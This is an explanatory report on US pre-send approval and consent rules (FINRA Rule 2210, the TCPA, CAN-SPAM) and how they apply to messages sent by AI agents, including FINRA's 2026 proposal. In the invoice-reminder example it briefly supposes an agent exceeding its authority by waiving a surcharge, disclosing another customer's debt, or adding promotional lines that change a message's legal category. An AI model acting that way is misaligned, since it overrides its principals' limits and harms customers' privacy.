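# Mandatory approval and consent before a message is sent: FINRA Rule 2210, US robocall law and messages sent by AI agents

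## Who can stop a message before it is sent

American companies send most messages without anyone's formal permission and answer later for any false statements in them. Some rules, however, require a particular person to agree before a message is sent. Rule 2210 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the body that regulates US stockbrokers, requires a qualified supervisor to approve most written messages that a brokerage sends to the investing public. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), a federal statute from 1991, requires callers to get the recipient's agreement before making many kinds of automated call or sending many kinds of automated text.

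Both rules predate AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, such as sending an email or placing a call. An agent's external messages are the emails, texts, calls, posts and other communications that reach someone outside the organisation or household that runs it. Whether a human should have to approve each of these messages is a new question, but for decades lawmakers and regulators have required approval or consent before other messages could be sent.

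### Brokerages and their supervisors

A broker-dealer is a firm that buys and sells securities, such as stocks and bonds, for its customers (as broker), for its own account (as dealer) or both. Most broker-dealers must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. According to the SEC's *Broker-Dealer Registration*, they must also join a self-regulatory organisation, a non-government body that writes rules for its members and punishes those who break them, under the SEC's supervision. Firms that sell securities to the public must currently join FINRA. FINRA examines each member at least every four years. It can suspend or ban firms and brokers, and it can order them to repay investors. It has no such power over other kinds of financial firm or over businesses outside finance.

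Under Rule 2210, the approver is a registered principal. FINRA's *1220. Registration Categories* defines a principal as someone actively engaged in managing the firm's securities business, including supervision, and requires that person to register and usually to pass an exam. The general exam has 150 questions, according to FINRA's *Series 24* page, and candidates must also pass at least one other qualifying exam. A general principal may supervise advertising, among other activities. The approver has therefore studied the rules and can lose a career over a bad decision, while a person who taps "allow" on a phone screen may have neither that training nor a career at stake.

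Under Rule 2210, whether a message needs approval before it is sent depends mainly on the number of recipients. A written message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a "retail communication" and generally needs a principal's approval before use. One that reaches 25 or fewer is "correspondence", which the firm may supervise in other ways.

### Robocalls

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telephone traffic and writes the detailed rules under the TCPA. Its consumer guide, *Stop Unwanted Robocalls and Texts*, defines a robocall as a call made with an autodialer or one that contains a prerecorded or artificial voice. The statute defines an autodialer by its use of a random or sequential number generator. A text from an autodialer also counts as a robocall.

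Many robocalls are lawful. For example, a school may call home phones without prior consent to play a recorded notice that it is closing. A robocall to a mobile phone, however, requires the "prior express consent of the called party" under the statute (govinfo's edition), with a few exceptions such as emergencies. The FCC treats an AI-generated voice as an artificial voice, so an AI agent that speaks on the phone is making robocalls even if it dials one number at a time.

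### What an AI agent does when it sends a message

There is no agreed definition of an agent, as the AI company Anthropic acknowledged when it set out to count the things agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. Other definitions specify little or no human involvement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agents as working "with little to no human oversight", and Greg Ruppert, writing as a senior FINRA executive in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, describes them as completing tasks "without human intervention". In practice, human involvement varies, and an agent that must ask for approval before every email is still an agent, so Anthropic's definition is more useful here.

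A user states a goal, such as chasing overdue invoices. A language model reads the goal and whatever its tools return, which might include the ledger or last month's emails. It then produces a request that names a tool and fills in the recipient, subject line and body. The model cannot send anything by itself, so the ordinary software around it, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls scaffolding, passes the request to the mail service.

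A person can stop an agent's message after it is requested and before it is sent. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of security measures for agents, calls this runtime approval and finds that it is the only kind of measure that pauses the agent and leaves the decision to a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an office assistant that states in plain language what it is about to do, shows a preview of the message, and waits for the user's explicit confirmation. The software rejects any external email that the user has not confirmed, and the model loses reward during training for trying to send one.

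Under action-level sign-off, a human approves each action, here each message, before it happens, rather than approving the system that acts. Many products in the *Reframing* survey offer an "always allow" button or something like it, which approves the current message and all later ones of its kind. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks before it modifies anything, but users can give it what Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* calls "persistent permissions for routine tasks". Other designs combine several related actions into one decision. In all of these cases the user has approved something, but may not have read every message that is sent.

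It is hard to measure how often a human is present at all. Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls, the single requests described above, from customers who build on its models. A human appeared to be in the loop "in some way" for 73% of them, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. Anthropic's own model classified the calls, and nearly half of them came from software engineering. The 0.8% figure is therefore a poor guide to an agent whose whole job is correspondence, because almost every consequential action it takes is irreversible.

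### Approval, consent and penalties

A message can have faulty content or be unwelcome, and the available safeguards do not cover both problems equally. A reviewer on the sender's side who must approve a message before it is sent can catch a false claim or a missing warning. But the reviewer works for the sender, shares the sender's interest in the sale, and is not the person an unwelcome message would disturb.

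Recipients consent to being contacted, not to what a message says. A patient who agrees to automated calls from a pharmacy has agreed to who may call and how. She has not seen what the pharmacy will say, and she may have agreed long before anyone wrote it. The FCC's guide says robocalls to mobile phones need consent "regardless of the call's content", so even an accurate call is unlawful without it. A consumer can also withdraw consent at any time and in any reasonable manner, which stops future messages but not those already sent.

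Other rules rely on checks and penalties after a message is sent, and US law on marketing email relies on these almost entirely. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains in its guide for businesses that under the CAN-SPAM Act, a company can send advertisements by email without anyone's consent. It must not disguise who sent them or use deceptive subject lines, and it must offer a way to opt out and honour opt-outs within 10 business days. Each email that breaks the rules can bring a penalty of up to $53,088, and a company that hires another firm to do the mailing is still responsible. Senders can therefore write as fast as they like. The penalty is heavy for a company with an address and a bank account, but much weaker against people a regulator cannot find. The FCC acknowledges that technology now lets illegal callers ring cheaply from anywhere in the world and hide behind false numbers.

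Most regimes combine the three. A principal must approve a brokerage's advertisement before it is sent, but the same content standards apply to messages no principal has read, and FINRA can ask to see any of them later. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), the firm is responsible for its communications whether a human or an AI system generated them. The notice also proposes letting firms decide which retail communications need prior approval, so this combination may soon change.

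### Five questions for every case

"A human approves it" can describe very different arrangements. Five questions separate them.

1. Who says yes? It may be a licensed supervisor, the recipient, the owner of a small business, or whichever employee happens to be logged in.
2. To what unit? A yes can cover one text, a template, a caller, or a whole category of calls. The larger the unit, the less the approver has seen of any particular message.
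3. At what moment? A principal approves a retail communication before its first use, and the firm may then use it again. Consent to calls can be years old when the telephone rings.
4. What record is kept? FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* makes the firm keep a copy of each retail communication, its dates of first and last use, the name of the principal who approved it and the date of the approval. If no principal approved it before use, the firm must record who prepared or distributed it.
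5. What happens if the step is skipped? A legal duty cannot physically hold a message back. A brochure without a principal's approval reaches investors just the same, and the firm faces discipline if FINRA finds out. Software can do what the law cannot: in the design from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, an email without confirmation does not leave.

### One payment reminder, three senders

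In a sample email in the FTC's guide, a supplier tells a business customer that it has shipped 25,000 widgets, asks for $1,000 by June 30th, and warns of a 10% surcharge for late payment. A line at the end advertises a new range of mini-widgets. The FTC thinks this is most likely a "transactional or relationship" message, so the only CAN-SPAM requirement that applies is truthful routing information. Rule 2210 binds only broker-dealers, and the TCPA's consent rule covers calls and texts, so neither requires anyone to approve the email or consent to it before it is sent.

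Suppose a clerk in the supplier's accounts department writes the email. The clerk reads it while writing and sends it a moment later, so the same person writes and approves it. The approval covers one email, and the record is a copy in the sent folder. If the clerk gets the surcharge wrong, one customer receives an incorrect email.

Now the supplier buys a mailing program. Somebody writes a template with blanks for the name, the amount and the date, and a manager reads it and switches the program on. The program then fills in the blanks and emails every customer whose payment is late, perhaps for years. The manager has approved every sentence without seeing a finished email, which is reasonable because the wording cannot change. The data can still be wrong, however, and the program may ask for payment from a customer who paid yesterday.

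When an AI agent writes each reminder afresh, there is no template for a manager to read beforehand. The agent can choose a friendlier tone for a customer whose order history shows that they always pay a week late. It can also waive the surcharge to keep the customer happy, or mention what another customer owes. Ruppert's list of risks covers both problems in general terms, saying that agents may exceed the authority their user meant to give them and may disclose sensitive information. The supplier can approve the agent's instructions and test its output, but that is closer to hiring a clerk than to checking a text, because nobody has seen the messages the agent will write.

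Businesses can already buy something close to this. Intuit, which makes the QuickBooks accounting software, sells an AI feature that drafts personalised invoice reminders. Intuit's *Delivering done for you* describes a form of action-level sign-off in which the owner sees the draft beside excerpts from documents and past dealings that explain its tone, and approves it before it is sent. Intuit's *Get started with the Payments Agent* describes another arrangement, in which the agent proposes a schedule of reminders for the owner to review and approve, and writes an editable message with the invoice number, name and due date. Approving a schedule settles when customers will hear from the business, but does not by itself ensure that someone reads each email before it is sent. Intuit says that users who send reminders with its AI assistant get paid an average of five days faster, which gives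 owners a good reason to approve drafts promptly.

Small changes to the reminder would make the other rules apply. If the agent called the customer's mobile and spoke the same words in a synthetic voice, the supplier would need the customer's consent first. If the supplier were a brokerage and sent the same reminder to 30 retail clients, Rule 2210 would not require a principal's prior approval as long as the text made no recommendation and promoted nothing. Approval would be required if the reminder ended with a plug for a new fund, like the line about mini-widgets. A clerk or a template would add such a line only if a person decided to, but an agent that composes freely might add it to some emails and not others, changing a message's legal category without anyone at the firm noticing.

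What counts as a single item for approval is also less clear than it was. A template that goes to a thousand investors is one retail communication, and one principal can read it in a few minutes. Under the wording of Rule 2210, a thousand different emails, each to a single investor, appear to be a thousand pieces of correspondence, none of which needs approval before use, although together they reach as many people and contain far more sentences that could be false. If a person had to read every email, that person could stop any of them, as the clerk could, but the emails would go out at about the clerk's speed. Should a person still have to approve each external message an AI agent sends, or is it enough to approve the agent and check some of its messages?

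## How FINRA Rule 2210 makes a supervisor approve messages to investors

For decades, brokerages have had to work out which messages a supervisor must read before they go out and which the firm can check by other means. Under Rule 2210, this depends on how many people receive a message, who they are, whether it promotes anything and where it appears.

### Three classes of message

Paragraph (a) of FINRA's published rule divides written messages, including electronic ones, into retail communications, correspondence and institutional communications. A message is a retail communication if it reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, and correspondence if it reaches 25 or fewer. A retail investor is anyone who is not an institutional investor, whether or not they have an account at the firm. Institutional communications go only to institutional investors, such as government bodies,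 other brokerages and retirement plans with at least 100 participants. The SEC's order approving these classes, in the Federal Register (2012), also counts any person or company with at least $50 million in assets as an institutional investor. Firms write their own procedures for reviewing institutional communications, and a principal does not have to read each one before use.

The count covers any 30-day period, so a broker cannot avoid approval for a message to 40 customers by emailing 20 this week and 20 next week. It also includes everyone to whom the firm makes the message available, so a page on a public website is a retail communication even if hardly anyone opens it.

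The rule is less clear about forwarded messages. An industry association asked FINRA to count only the people to whom a firm sends a message directly. According to the Federal Register, FINRA agreed that a firm is generally not responsible when someone else independently forwards its message, but said each case would depend on its facts. FINRA's FAQ on the rule is more definite about institutional communications. An email to an institution does not become a retail communication just because the institution can forward it. But if a firm learns that an institution is forwarding the firm's emails to retail investors, the firm must treat later messages to that institution as retail communications until it reasonably concludes that the forwarding has stopped.

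Unscripted speech needs no approval. A broker who speaks at a seminar or on the radio must still be fair and balanced, and the firm must train its speakers and check that they follow its procedures. But if brokers use a telephone sales script with more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, the script counts as a retail communication and a principal must approve it first.

### What the principal checks

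Paragraph (b)(1)(A) requires an "appropriately qualified registered principal" to approve each retail communication before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA, whichever comes first. If a firm plans to file a brochure on 1 March and mail it on 20 March, the principal must approve it before the 1 March filing. Paragraph (b)(1)(F) also requires approval before the firm files anything voluntarily, even a message that would otherwise need no approval.

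"Appropriately qualified" means that the principal's registration covers the product. The Series 26 registration covers investment companies and variable insurance contracts. Business development companies, which are funds that invest in smaller businesses, do not register as investment companies, so FINRA does not let a principal with only a Series 26 registration approve their advertisements. A principal with the general Series 24 registration may approve them. For research reports, (b)(1)(B) allows a supervisory analyst to give approval instead of the principal.

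Approval is meant to make material more likely to meet the advertising standards before it reaches customers, according to *Notice to Members 06-45* (2006) from the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor. Some of those standards, now in paragraph (d), are broad. A message must be fair and balanced, give a sound basis for evaluating the facts, and contain nothing false, exaggerated or promissory. It must not leave out a material fact if the omission would mislead.

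Other standards are narrow and easy to check. A testimonial about the firm's advice or performance must disclose any payment above $100. An illustration that compares taxable with tax-deferred growth may not assume a return above 10% a year. A comparison between two investments must disclose all material differences, including costs, safety and tax. A careful assistant could verify the $100 disclosure, but judging whether a page about a complicated bond gives a balanced picture of its risks requires knowledge of the bond. This is presumably why the supervisor's registration has to match the product.

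In October 2026 the SEC approved a change to one of Rule 2210's content standards, which had banned predictions of investment performance except in mathematical illustrations, certain analysis tools and price targets in research reports. According to *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026), firms will also be able to present projected performance and targeted returns if they adopt written policies to ensure that a projection is relevant to the finances and objectives of its intended audience, explain the assumptions and risks behind it, and keep a record of its source. FINRA had first suggested the idea in 2017. SEC staff approved a narrower version in July 2024, but the commission put that approval on hold days later.

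The amendment concerns content, so a principal must still approve any retail communication that contains a projection. The principal's task becomes harder, because a ban only requires removing forecasts of returns that fall outside the exceptions. Now somebody has to decide which retail investors have the money and expertise to evaluate a forecast, since FINRA says projections generally do not belong in messages to the mass public. Almazora reports that when the figures come from an outside fund manager, FINRA expects the brokerage to evaluate the source and judge whether the available information supports the projection, but not to verify every assumption. The SEC's rule for investment advisers has similar conditions, and in 2024 the SEC fined five advisory firms that had advertised hypothetical performance without adopting the required policies about audience.

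Under (b)(4)(A), the firm's file on a retail communication must include the principal's name, the date of approval, the source of any statistical table, chart or other illustration, and a copy of any fund ranking the message uses. The rule does not require a record of what the principal questioned or changed, so the entry can be the same whether the principal studied a brochure for an hour or approved it unread. An examiner who suspects that the principal didn't read it will need other evidence.

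### Messages that need no prior approval

Under (b)(1)(C), a brokerage can use another firm's material without approving it again if that firm has filed it with FINRA and received a letter stating that it "appears to be consistent with applicable standards". The brokerage must keep a copy of the letter, follow any conditions in it and make no material changes to the content. For example, brokerages that sell a fund can hand out a brochure that the fund's distributor has filed this way. The principal who approved the brochure works for the distributor, which needed that approval before filing.

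Paragraph (b)(1)(D) exempts three further kinds of retail communication, provided that the firm supervises them as it supervises correspondence.

Firms don't have to approve a market letter, a commentary that falls short of a full research report, before sending it unless it makes a financial or investment recommendation. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2011) explains that FINRA dropped the advance approval requirement in 2009 so that firms could send market letters to traders and others who act on timely analysis.

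Posts on an "online interactive electronic forum" are also exempt from prior approval. FINRA distinguishes interactive content, typically a real-time exchange with other people, from static content, which a firm posts for the longer term and which does need approval. A post that only its author can edit may still count as interactive if readers can comment on it or share it in real time, and FINRA concedes that the distinction has become difficult to apply. Unlike the exemption for market letters, this one still applies when a post contains a recommendation, so a broker can recommend a stock in a live thread before any principal has read the post.

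The last kind is a message that makes no financial or investment recommendation and does not otherwise promote the firm's products or services. Examples in FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 12-29* are a message that an account statement is available online and a note of the date on which a security should pay a dividend. FINRA has not defined the limits of this exemption very clearly. In 2011 it told the SEC that messages intended to educate investors about products or services are not exempt, but in its published answers four years later it exempted factual explanations of individual retirement accounts. The same answers exempt a notice telling employees which investment options their retirement plan is replacing, but a headline promoting the new options can make the notice subject to filing with FINRA.

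Somebody therefore has to classify a message before the firm knows whether it needs a principal's approval, and that person is often the broker who wrote it. A broker who mistakes a promotional sentence for an informative one will send the message without approval.

FINRA can also exempt a firm from the approval requirement for good cause, under (b)(1)(E). *Regulatory Notice 12-29* says FINRA intends to use this power only in unique circumstances, and that if all firms deserved the same relief, it would propose changing the rule instead.

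### How firms supervise correspondence

A firm can send correspondence before a principal has read it, but must still supervise that correspondence. FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires each firm to write procedures, suited to its business, size, structure and customers, for reviewing incoming and outgoing correspondence. The review must identify complaints, customers' instructions, matters involving customers' funds and securities, and subjects that other rules require firms to review. Beyond that, the firm decides how much to review based on risk.

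If a firm lets any correspondence go out unreviewed, it must train its staff in the procedures, document the training, and monitor whether they follow the procedures. A small firm might have a principal read everything that names a security and a sample of the rest, while a large one will probably rely on software.

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-10* (2014) allows a firm to use software that searches messages for listed words and flags those that need a closer look. A principal who relies on such a tool must understand its limitations, and is responsible if its criteria are so deficient that the system is not reasonably designed. If the tool doesn't flag a message, the firm can use an electronic record of the scan as proof that it reviewed the message. Correspondence can therefore pass review under Rule 3110 without a person reading it.

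When a person reviews a message, FINRA requires a record of the reviewer, the message, the date and any action the firm took on a significant regulatory problem. The rule also states that "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review". Rule 2210 has no such statement about approving retail communications, although a principal could just as easily approve one without reading it. A principal may delegate the review of correspondence to an unregistered person but remains responsible for it.

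Under Rule 3110, a firm's procedures must also prevent supervisors from supervising their own activities, reporting to people they supervise, or having those people determine their pay or continued employment. This partly addresses the worry that a reviewer on the sender's side shares the sender's interest in the sale, but the principal and the broker still work for the same firm. A one-person firm cannot separate the roles, so the rule allows an exception if the firm documents its reasons and explains how its arrangements otherwise provide proper supervision.

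### Filing with FINRA

Filing adds a review by FINRA's own staff, in its Advertising Regulation Department. The deadline depends on the firm and the product.

- **At least 10 business days before first use.** For its first year as a FINRA member, a firm must file retail communications that it puts out in public media, such as websites, newspapers and television. Every firm must also file retail communications about security futures, and those that compare investment funds using a ranking that the fund company or an affiliate created. In these product cases the firm must hold the message back until it has made any changes that FINRA specifies.
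- **Within 10 business days of first use.** This covers retail communications that promote or recommend particular mutual funds, exchange-traded funds and other registered investment companies. It also covers those about certain public partnerships, mortgage-backed securities and structured products.
- **No filing.** Correspondence, institutional communications, posts on interactive forums and messages that promote nothing are all exempt. An established firm's advertisement for its ordinary share-dealing service is on neither list above, so the firm need not file it either, although a principal must approve it.

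When a firm files after first use, FINRA cannot protect the first people who read the message. But it can identify the approver immediately, because each filing must give the principal's name, title and registration number. FINRA may also ask any firm to submit written communications for a spot check, including those exempt from filing.

If the department decides that a firm has departed from the rule's standards, it can use (c)(1)(B) to require the firm to file all its communications, or those about particular products or services, at least 10 business days before first use. The requirement takes effect 21 days after FINRA serves written notice, and the firm can ask for a hearing before then.

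Paragraph (c)(7)(A) exempts a firm from filing a communication again if it reuses it without material change. FINRA does not consider a new colour scheme, a layout for mobile phones or a fund's new name to be material. Paragraph (c)(7)(B) exempts new versions of a filed template if the firm updates only certain content. This includes statistics and other non-narrative information. It also includes narrative that describes market events during the period without predicting anything, reports factual changes in a fund's holdings, or comes from the fund's regulatory filings. The exemption did not cover narrative updates when the rule took effect in 2013.

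A fund company can therefore file a fact sheet once and issue a new version every quarter. The exemption works because a reader of the original can foresee roughly what later versions will contain. It does not cover new writing, such as a paragraph predicting next quarter's returns or a new argument for buying the fund. On its face, (c)(7)(B) covers only filing, not the principal's approval. However, *Regulatory Notice 12-29* traces the exemption partly to an earlier staff interpretation. FINRA describes that interpretation as dealing with approval and records as well as filing when a firm updates the statistics in a template.

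### One market note, four uses

Suppose a broker at an established firm writes a one-page note on the week's bond market. One version contains only the news that yields rose after an inflation report. A second version adds a closing line recommending a particular bond fund.

| Where the note goes | News only | News plus the recommended fund |
|---|---|---|
| Email to 20 clients | No prior approval, supervision as correspondence | No prior approval, supervision as correspondence |
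| Email to 30 clients | No prior approval, supervision as correspondence | A principal approves it first, and the firm files it within 10 business days of first use |
| Page on the firm's website | No prior approval, supervision as correspondence | A principal approves it first, and the firm files it within 10 business days of first use |
| Live reply in an online forum | No prior approval, supervision as correspondence | No prior approval and no filing under Rule 2210, supervision as correspondence |

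If the note goes to 20 clients, a principal doesn't have to review or approve it first unless the firm's own procedures say otherwise. For example, the firm might route every email that names a fund to a principal. The ban on misleading claims applies either way, and the firm must record who prepared the note and who reviewed it, if anyone did.

With 30 clients, the closing line determines whether a principal must approve the message before it is sent. FINRA says that general market commentary needs no approval when the firm is not using it to promote a product or service, so the broker can send the news version right away. A principal must first read the version with the recommendation and check, among other things, that the recommendation has a reasonable basis. If the broker sends that version to 20 clients and decides a week later to send it to 10 more, the second batch takes the total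 past 25, and the broker should get approval before sending it.

A principal must also approve the recommendation before the firm posts it on its website. If a principal has already approved the email to 30 clients, the text of the rule suggests that the unchanged note does not need a second approval, because (b)(1)(A) applies to each communication, not each use of it. The firm also does not have to file a printed piece again when it puts it online without material change. The principal may still want to review the note again, because paragraph (d) requires explanations suited to the audience, and website visitors may need more explanation than existing clients. A firm in its first year of membership would have to file the page at least 10 business days before posting it, so a weekly market note would be at least two weeks old when it appeared.

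In the forum, a customer asks what rising yields mean for savers, and the broker replies with the substance of the note, including the fund. No principal has to approve the reply before it is posted, even though thousands of people may read it. Principals supervise such replies afterwards, through whatever sampling, keyword searches or other checks the firm uses for correspondence. If the broker instead posts the note as fixed text on a profile page, it is static content and needs approval first. Interactive posts are not always exempt from filing, since FINRA notes that SEC staff expect firms to file certain ones under the laws on investment funds.

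The 30 clients therefore get more protection than the forum's thousands of readers. Audience size explains why the 30-client email needs approval and the 20-client email does not, but not why the forum is treated differently. FINRA gave up prior approval for forum posts because waiting for a principal's approval would delay the conversation. The posts are still subject to the content standards and later review.

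### How the line came to be drawn at 25

NASD changed its rules on letters to customers twice in three years. Before 2003, "correspondence" meant a message to a single current or prospective customer. That year, the SEC approved a wider definition that covered messages to any number of existing customers and to fewer than 25 prospective ones. NASD wanted to give firms more flexibility with certain emails and form letters. Under the new definition, a firm could send the same sales letter to all its customers without a principal's approval, but needed approval to send it to 25 or more prospective customers.

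NASD then found that some of these letters to existing customers raised the same concerns as advertisements. In January 2006 it proposed that a principal should approve any letter or email sent to 25 or more existing retail customers within a 30-day period, unless the message was purely clerical. According to the SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2006), five organisations commented, and two of them, including the brokerage Edward D. Jones, supported the plan without reservation. The other three had doubts, and their objections resemble much of the argument about AI agents.

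The Financial Services Institute, an industry group, warned that advisers would be unable to get urgent information to clients quickly, and that firms might cut back on email to avoid the expense. Financial Network Investment Corporation, a brokerage, said that firms could not easily monitor which emails needed approval and might end up requiring it for all of them. Both wanted data showing a widespread problem. Evolve Securities, another brokerage, thought that prior approval burdened "good people" who follow rules without changing the behaviour of "bad people". The institute suggested requiring approval only at firms that had broken the existing rules, for 12 months at a time.

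NASD replied that firms already needed approval for emails to 25 or more prospective customers, so the system was evidently workable. It denied that a problem had to be pervasive before it could act, and said it was better to anticipate problems. It did agree to broaden the exemption, which in the proposal had covered only clerical letters. The final rule required approval only if a letter made a financial or investment recommendation or otherwise promoted the firm's products or services. That wording remains in today's (b)(1)(D).

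The SEC sided with NASD and commended it for not waiting until more inappropriate material reached customers. Its reasoning on consistency is sound, because a misleading letter can harm an existing customer as easily as a prospective one. But the SEC had little evidence about effectiveness. Its order contains no figures on how many letters had misled customers or how many a principal would have stopped, and the critics had no measurements of the delay they feared. The SEC also didn't explain in the order why the threshold should be 25 recipients rather than 10 or 100. The change took effect on 1 December 2006.

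By then NASD sorted messages into six categories, among them advertisements, sales literature, correspondence and public appearances. Firms that belonged to the New York Stock Exchange also had to follow a separate exchange rule that required an "allied member, supervisory analyst or qualified person" to approve advertisements and sales literature. In 2011 FINRA proposed a single rule with the three classes used today. One commenter asked it to keep treating all messages to existing retail customers as correspondence. According to the Federal Register, FINRA refused because, it said, recommendations and promotions sent to large numbers of retail investors should get additional scrutiny whether or not the recipients are customers.

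The SEC approved the new consolidated rule in March 2012, and it took effect on 4 February 2013. The rule also raised the threshold for prior approval by one person. Since 2006, a promotional letter to exactly 25 existing customers had needed a principal's approval before the firm sent it. The new definition classed that letter as correspondence, so the firm could send it first and review it later.

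## FINRA's 2026 proposal to end mandatory pre-use approval

In Regulatory Notice 26-14, published on 9 July 2026, FINRA proposed that firms should usually decide for themselves whether a principal must approve correspondence and retail communications before use. This would be a much larger change than the 2013 rule, which moved the line between those two categories by one recipient. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called the plan one of the most significant efforts in over a decade to modernise how brokerages review their communications.

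The notice only asks for comments, so the current approval requirement stays in force. To change it, FINRA must file proposed text with the SEC and get the SEC's approval. The comment period closed on 11 September 2026, and it is unconfirmed whether FINRA has filed a proposal since then.

### How a firm would decide

Each firm would write procedures that suit its business, size and structure and specify which categories of retail communication need a principal's approval before use. The procedures would have to be "reasonably designed" to ensure that messages meet the content standards. A firm could continue its current practice by requiring approval for every category, and FINRA accepts that some firms may find this cheaper than building a new system.

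FINRA lists eight factors for firms to consider, and says there may be others:

1. The nature and complexity of the product or service, and how familiar the firm or the broker is with it.
2. The qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the message, including anyone paid for the content, involved in preparing it or endorsing it.
3. Whether the message makes a recommendation or otherwise promotes the firm's products or services.
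4. Whether it promotes something that an affiliate or another third party offers.
5. Whether it appears tailored to a specific audience or individual.
6. Whether it includes performance data, rankings or comparisons.
7. The medium and the method of distribution.
8. Any problems that the firm's own reviews or regulators' reviews have found in past communications about particular products, services or methods.

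Today, a principal must approve an email to 30 retail clients if it contains a recommendation. Under the proposal, the recommendation would be one of eight factors to consider. FINRA doesn't weight the factors or explain how to combine them. It also doesn't indicate whether tailoring, one of the factors, makes a message more or less risky. A message written for one client may be safer because it takes account of that client's finances. It may also be riskier, because the client is likely to treat it as personal advice and nobody else will read it and spot a mistake. An AI agent can tailor every message it writes, so a firm that uses one would need to decide how tailoring affects the risk.

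One firm might let the weekly bond note, which recommends a fund to 30 clients, go out without approval because the fund is simple, the broker is experienced and the note contains no performance figures. The same firm might require approval if the broker added a table of past returns or if an affiliate managed the fund. A more cautious firm might require approval in every case. FINRA could find both firms' procedures reasonable, so clients of different brokerages could receive the same note with different protection.

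A firm that does not review everything before use would have to train its brokers and other associated persons in the procedures and document the training. It would also need surveillance and follow-up to ensure they comply. It would have to keep evidence that it had carried out the procedures and provide that evidence to FINRA on request. Firms already have similar duties for correspondence and institutional communications.

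Training can improve the emails brokers write, but it can improve a language model's output only through the instructions staff give the model. The firm would therefore have to rely much more on testing and surveillance for messages from an AI agent.

The proposal would also make some violations harder to prove. Now, a firm that sends a promotional email to 1,000 retail clients without a principal's approval breaks the rule even if the email is accurate. Under the proposal, FINRA would have to show that the email violated the content standards, that the firm ignored its own procedures, or that those procedures were inadequate.

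### What would change and what would stay

| Message or duty | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Promotional email to more than 25 retail investors | A principal approves it before use | The firm's procedures determine whether it needs approval before use |
| Static social media post that promotes a product | A principal approves it before use | The firm's procedures determine whether it needs approval before use |
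| Interactive social media post | No prior approval, supervision as correspondence | The firm's procedures determine whether it needs approval before use |
| Retail research report | A principal or supervisory analyst approves it before use | Substantially the same |
| Any communication that a firm files with FINRA | A principal approves it before filing | The same |
| Fund advertisement with a self-published performance ranking or comparison | The firm files it at least 10 business days before first use | The firm files it within 10 business days of first use |
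| A new firm's advertising in public media | The firm files it before use for a year from the start of membership | The firm files it before use for a year from its first filing |

The proposal would apply the same risk-based standard to all social media communications, ending the distinction between static and interactive social media (Connors, Leon and colleagues, 2026, *FINRA Seeks to Modernize Rule 2210*). A broker's live reply recommending a fund would then go through the same assessment as an email recommending it. This would remove the odd result that thousands of forum readers get less protection than 30 clients.

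FINRA argues that the risk of a post depends on other things, such as who wrote it. Its example is "finfluencers", people who post about investing to an online following. They may lack qualifications or have conflicts of interest, whether they are answering a comment or publishing a fixed page. A firm that applied this reasoning could end up controlling some interactive posts more tightly than the current rule requires. But prior approval would slow a live conversation, so the firm might prefer to limit who may post and on what subjects.

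The general content standards would stay, and firms would remain responsible for everything they send. But FINRA also wants to drop several specific requirements for messages that recommend securities. For example, a retail communication must currently disclose whether the person who prepared it has a financial interest in the security. FINRA would rely instead on the general duty to be fair and balanced and a ban on presenting past recommendations unfairly. The SEC's Regulation Best Interest, which governs recommendations to retail customers, would still apply. For a person or a program, deciding whether a message is balanced takes more judgement than checking for a missing disclosure.

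The rule that a principal must approve a communication before filing would offer less protection than it does now. Firms file most fund advertisements after first use, within 10 business days. As FINRA describes the proposal, a firm whose procedures did not require prior approval could publish an advertisement to investors on a Monday, wait until the following week for a principal to review and approve it, and file it with FINRA a day later.

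### FINRA's reasons

The proposal is part of FINRA Forward, a wider review meant to modernise FINRA's rules and remove unnecessary burdens. FINRA's main reason for the proposal, besides the blurred line in social media, is AI.

To apply the current rule, a firm must know how widely a message will go and whether it promotes anything. FINRA says firms find this difficult with AI-generated messages, and that the messages' "potential speed and volume" makes it harder. If a system writes 50 emails a minute, a principal who can read 50 a day cannot approve them all before they are sent.

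Firms also want AI to do some of the checking. FINRA reports that commenters and others consider mandatory approval by a principal "incongruous with extensive use of AI to supervise, review or approve retail communications". Under the current rule, software can help a principal review an advertisement but cannot replace the principal's approval. The proposal would allow a firm to screen low-risk messages with software and have principals review the rest. It is unclear how far software could replace principals, because FINRA says the written procedures must provide for review by a qualified principal but does not say whether a principal must eventually read each message. FINRA also asks firms how they already use AI to approve communications, and does not rule out the practice.

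FINRA gives little evidence for these reasons. It says it has talked to firms about their use of AI, but gives no figures for how many AI-written messages they send, how long principals take to approve them or how much money the change would save. It expects firms that produce many retail communications to gain the most. It warns that small firms may struggle to pay for a new system, although they may also save money once it is running.

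FINRA acknowledges that oversight of some communications may decrease, but does not expect "any material loss of investor protections". It points to the unchanged content standards, the firm's continued responsibility, and the training and surveillance duties. These arguments are reasonable, but they are predictions about how firms will behave once they are no longer required to have a principal read messages before use.

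### How FINRA treats AI-written messages now

FINRA has no special rules for text written by an AI system. In Regulatory Notice 24-09, published in June 2024, FINRA described its rules as technologically neutral and reminded firms that they need a supervisory system tailored to their business.

FINRA had applied this principle to messages a month earlier, in two published answers. In one, it said that AI-generated communications must meet the same standards for content, supervision and record-keeping as any others. In the other, it said that firms must supervise chatbot messages as correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications, "depending on the nature and number of persons receiving" them.

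An AI-written email therefore needs a principal's prior approval in the same cases as one written by a person. This guidance does not require a person to approve a message just because AI wrote it.

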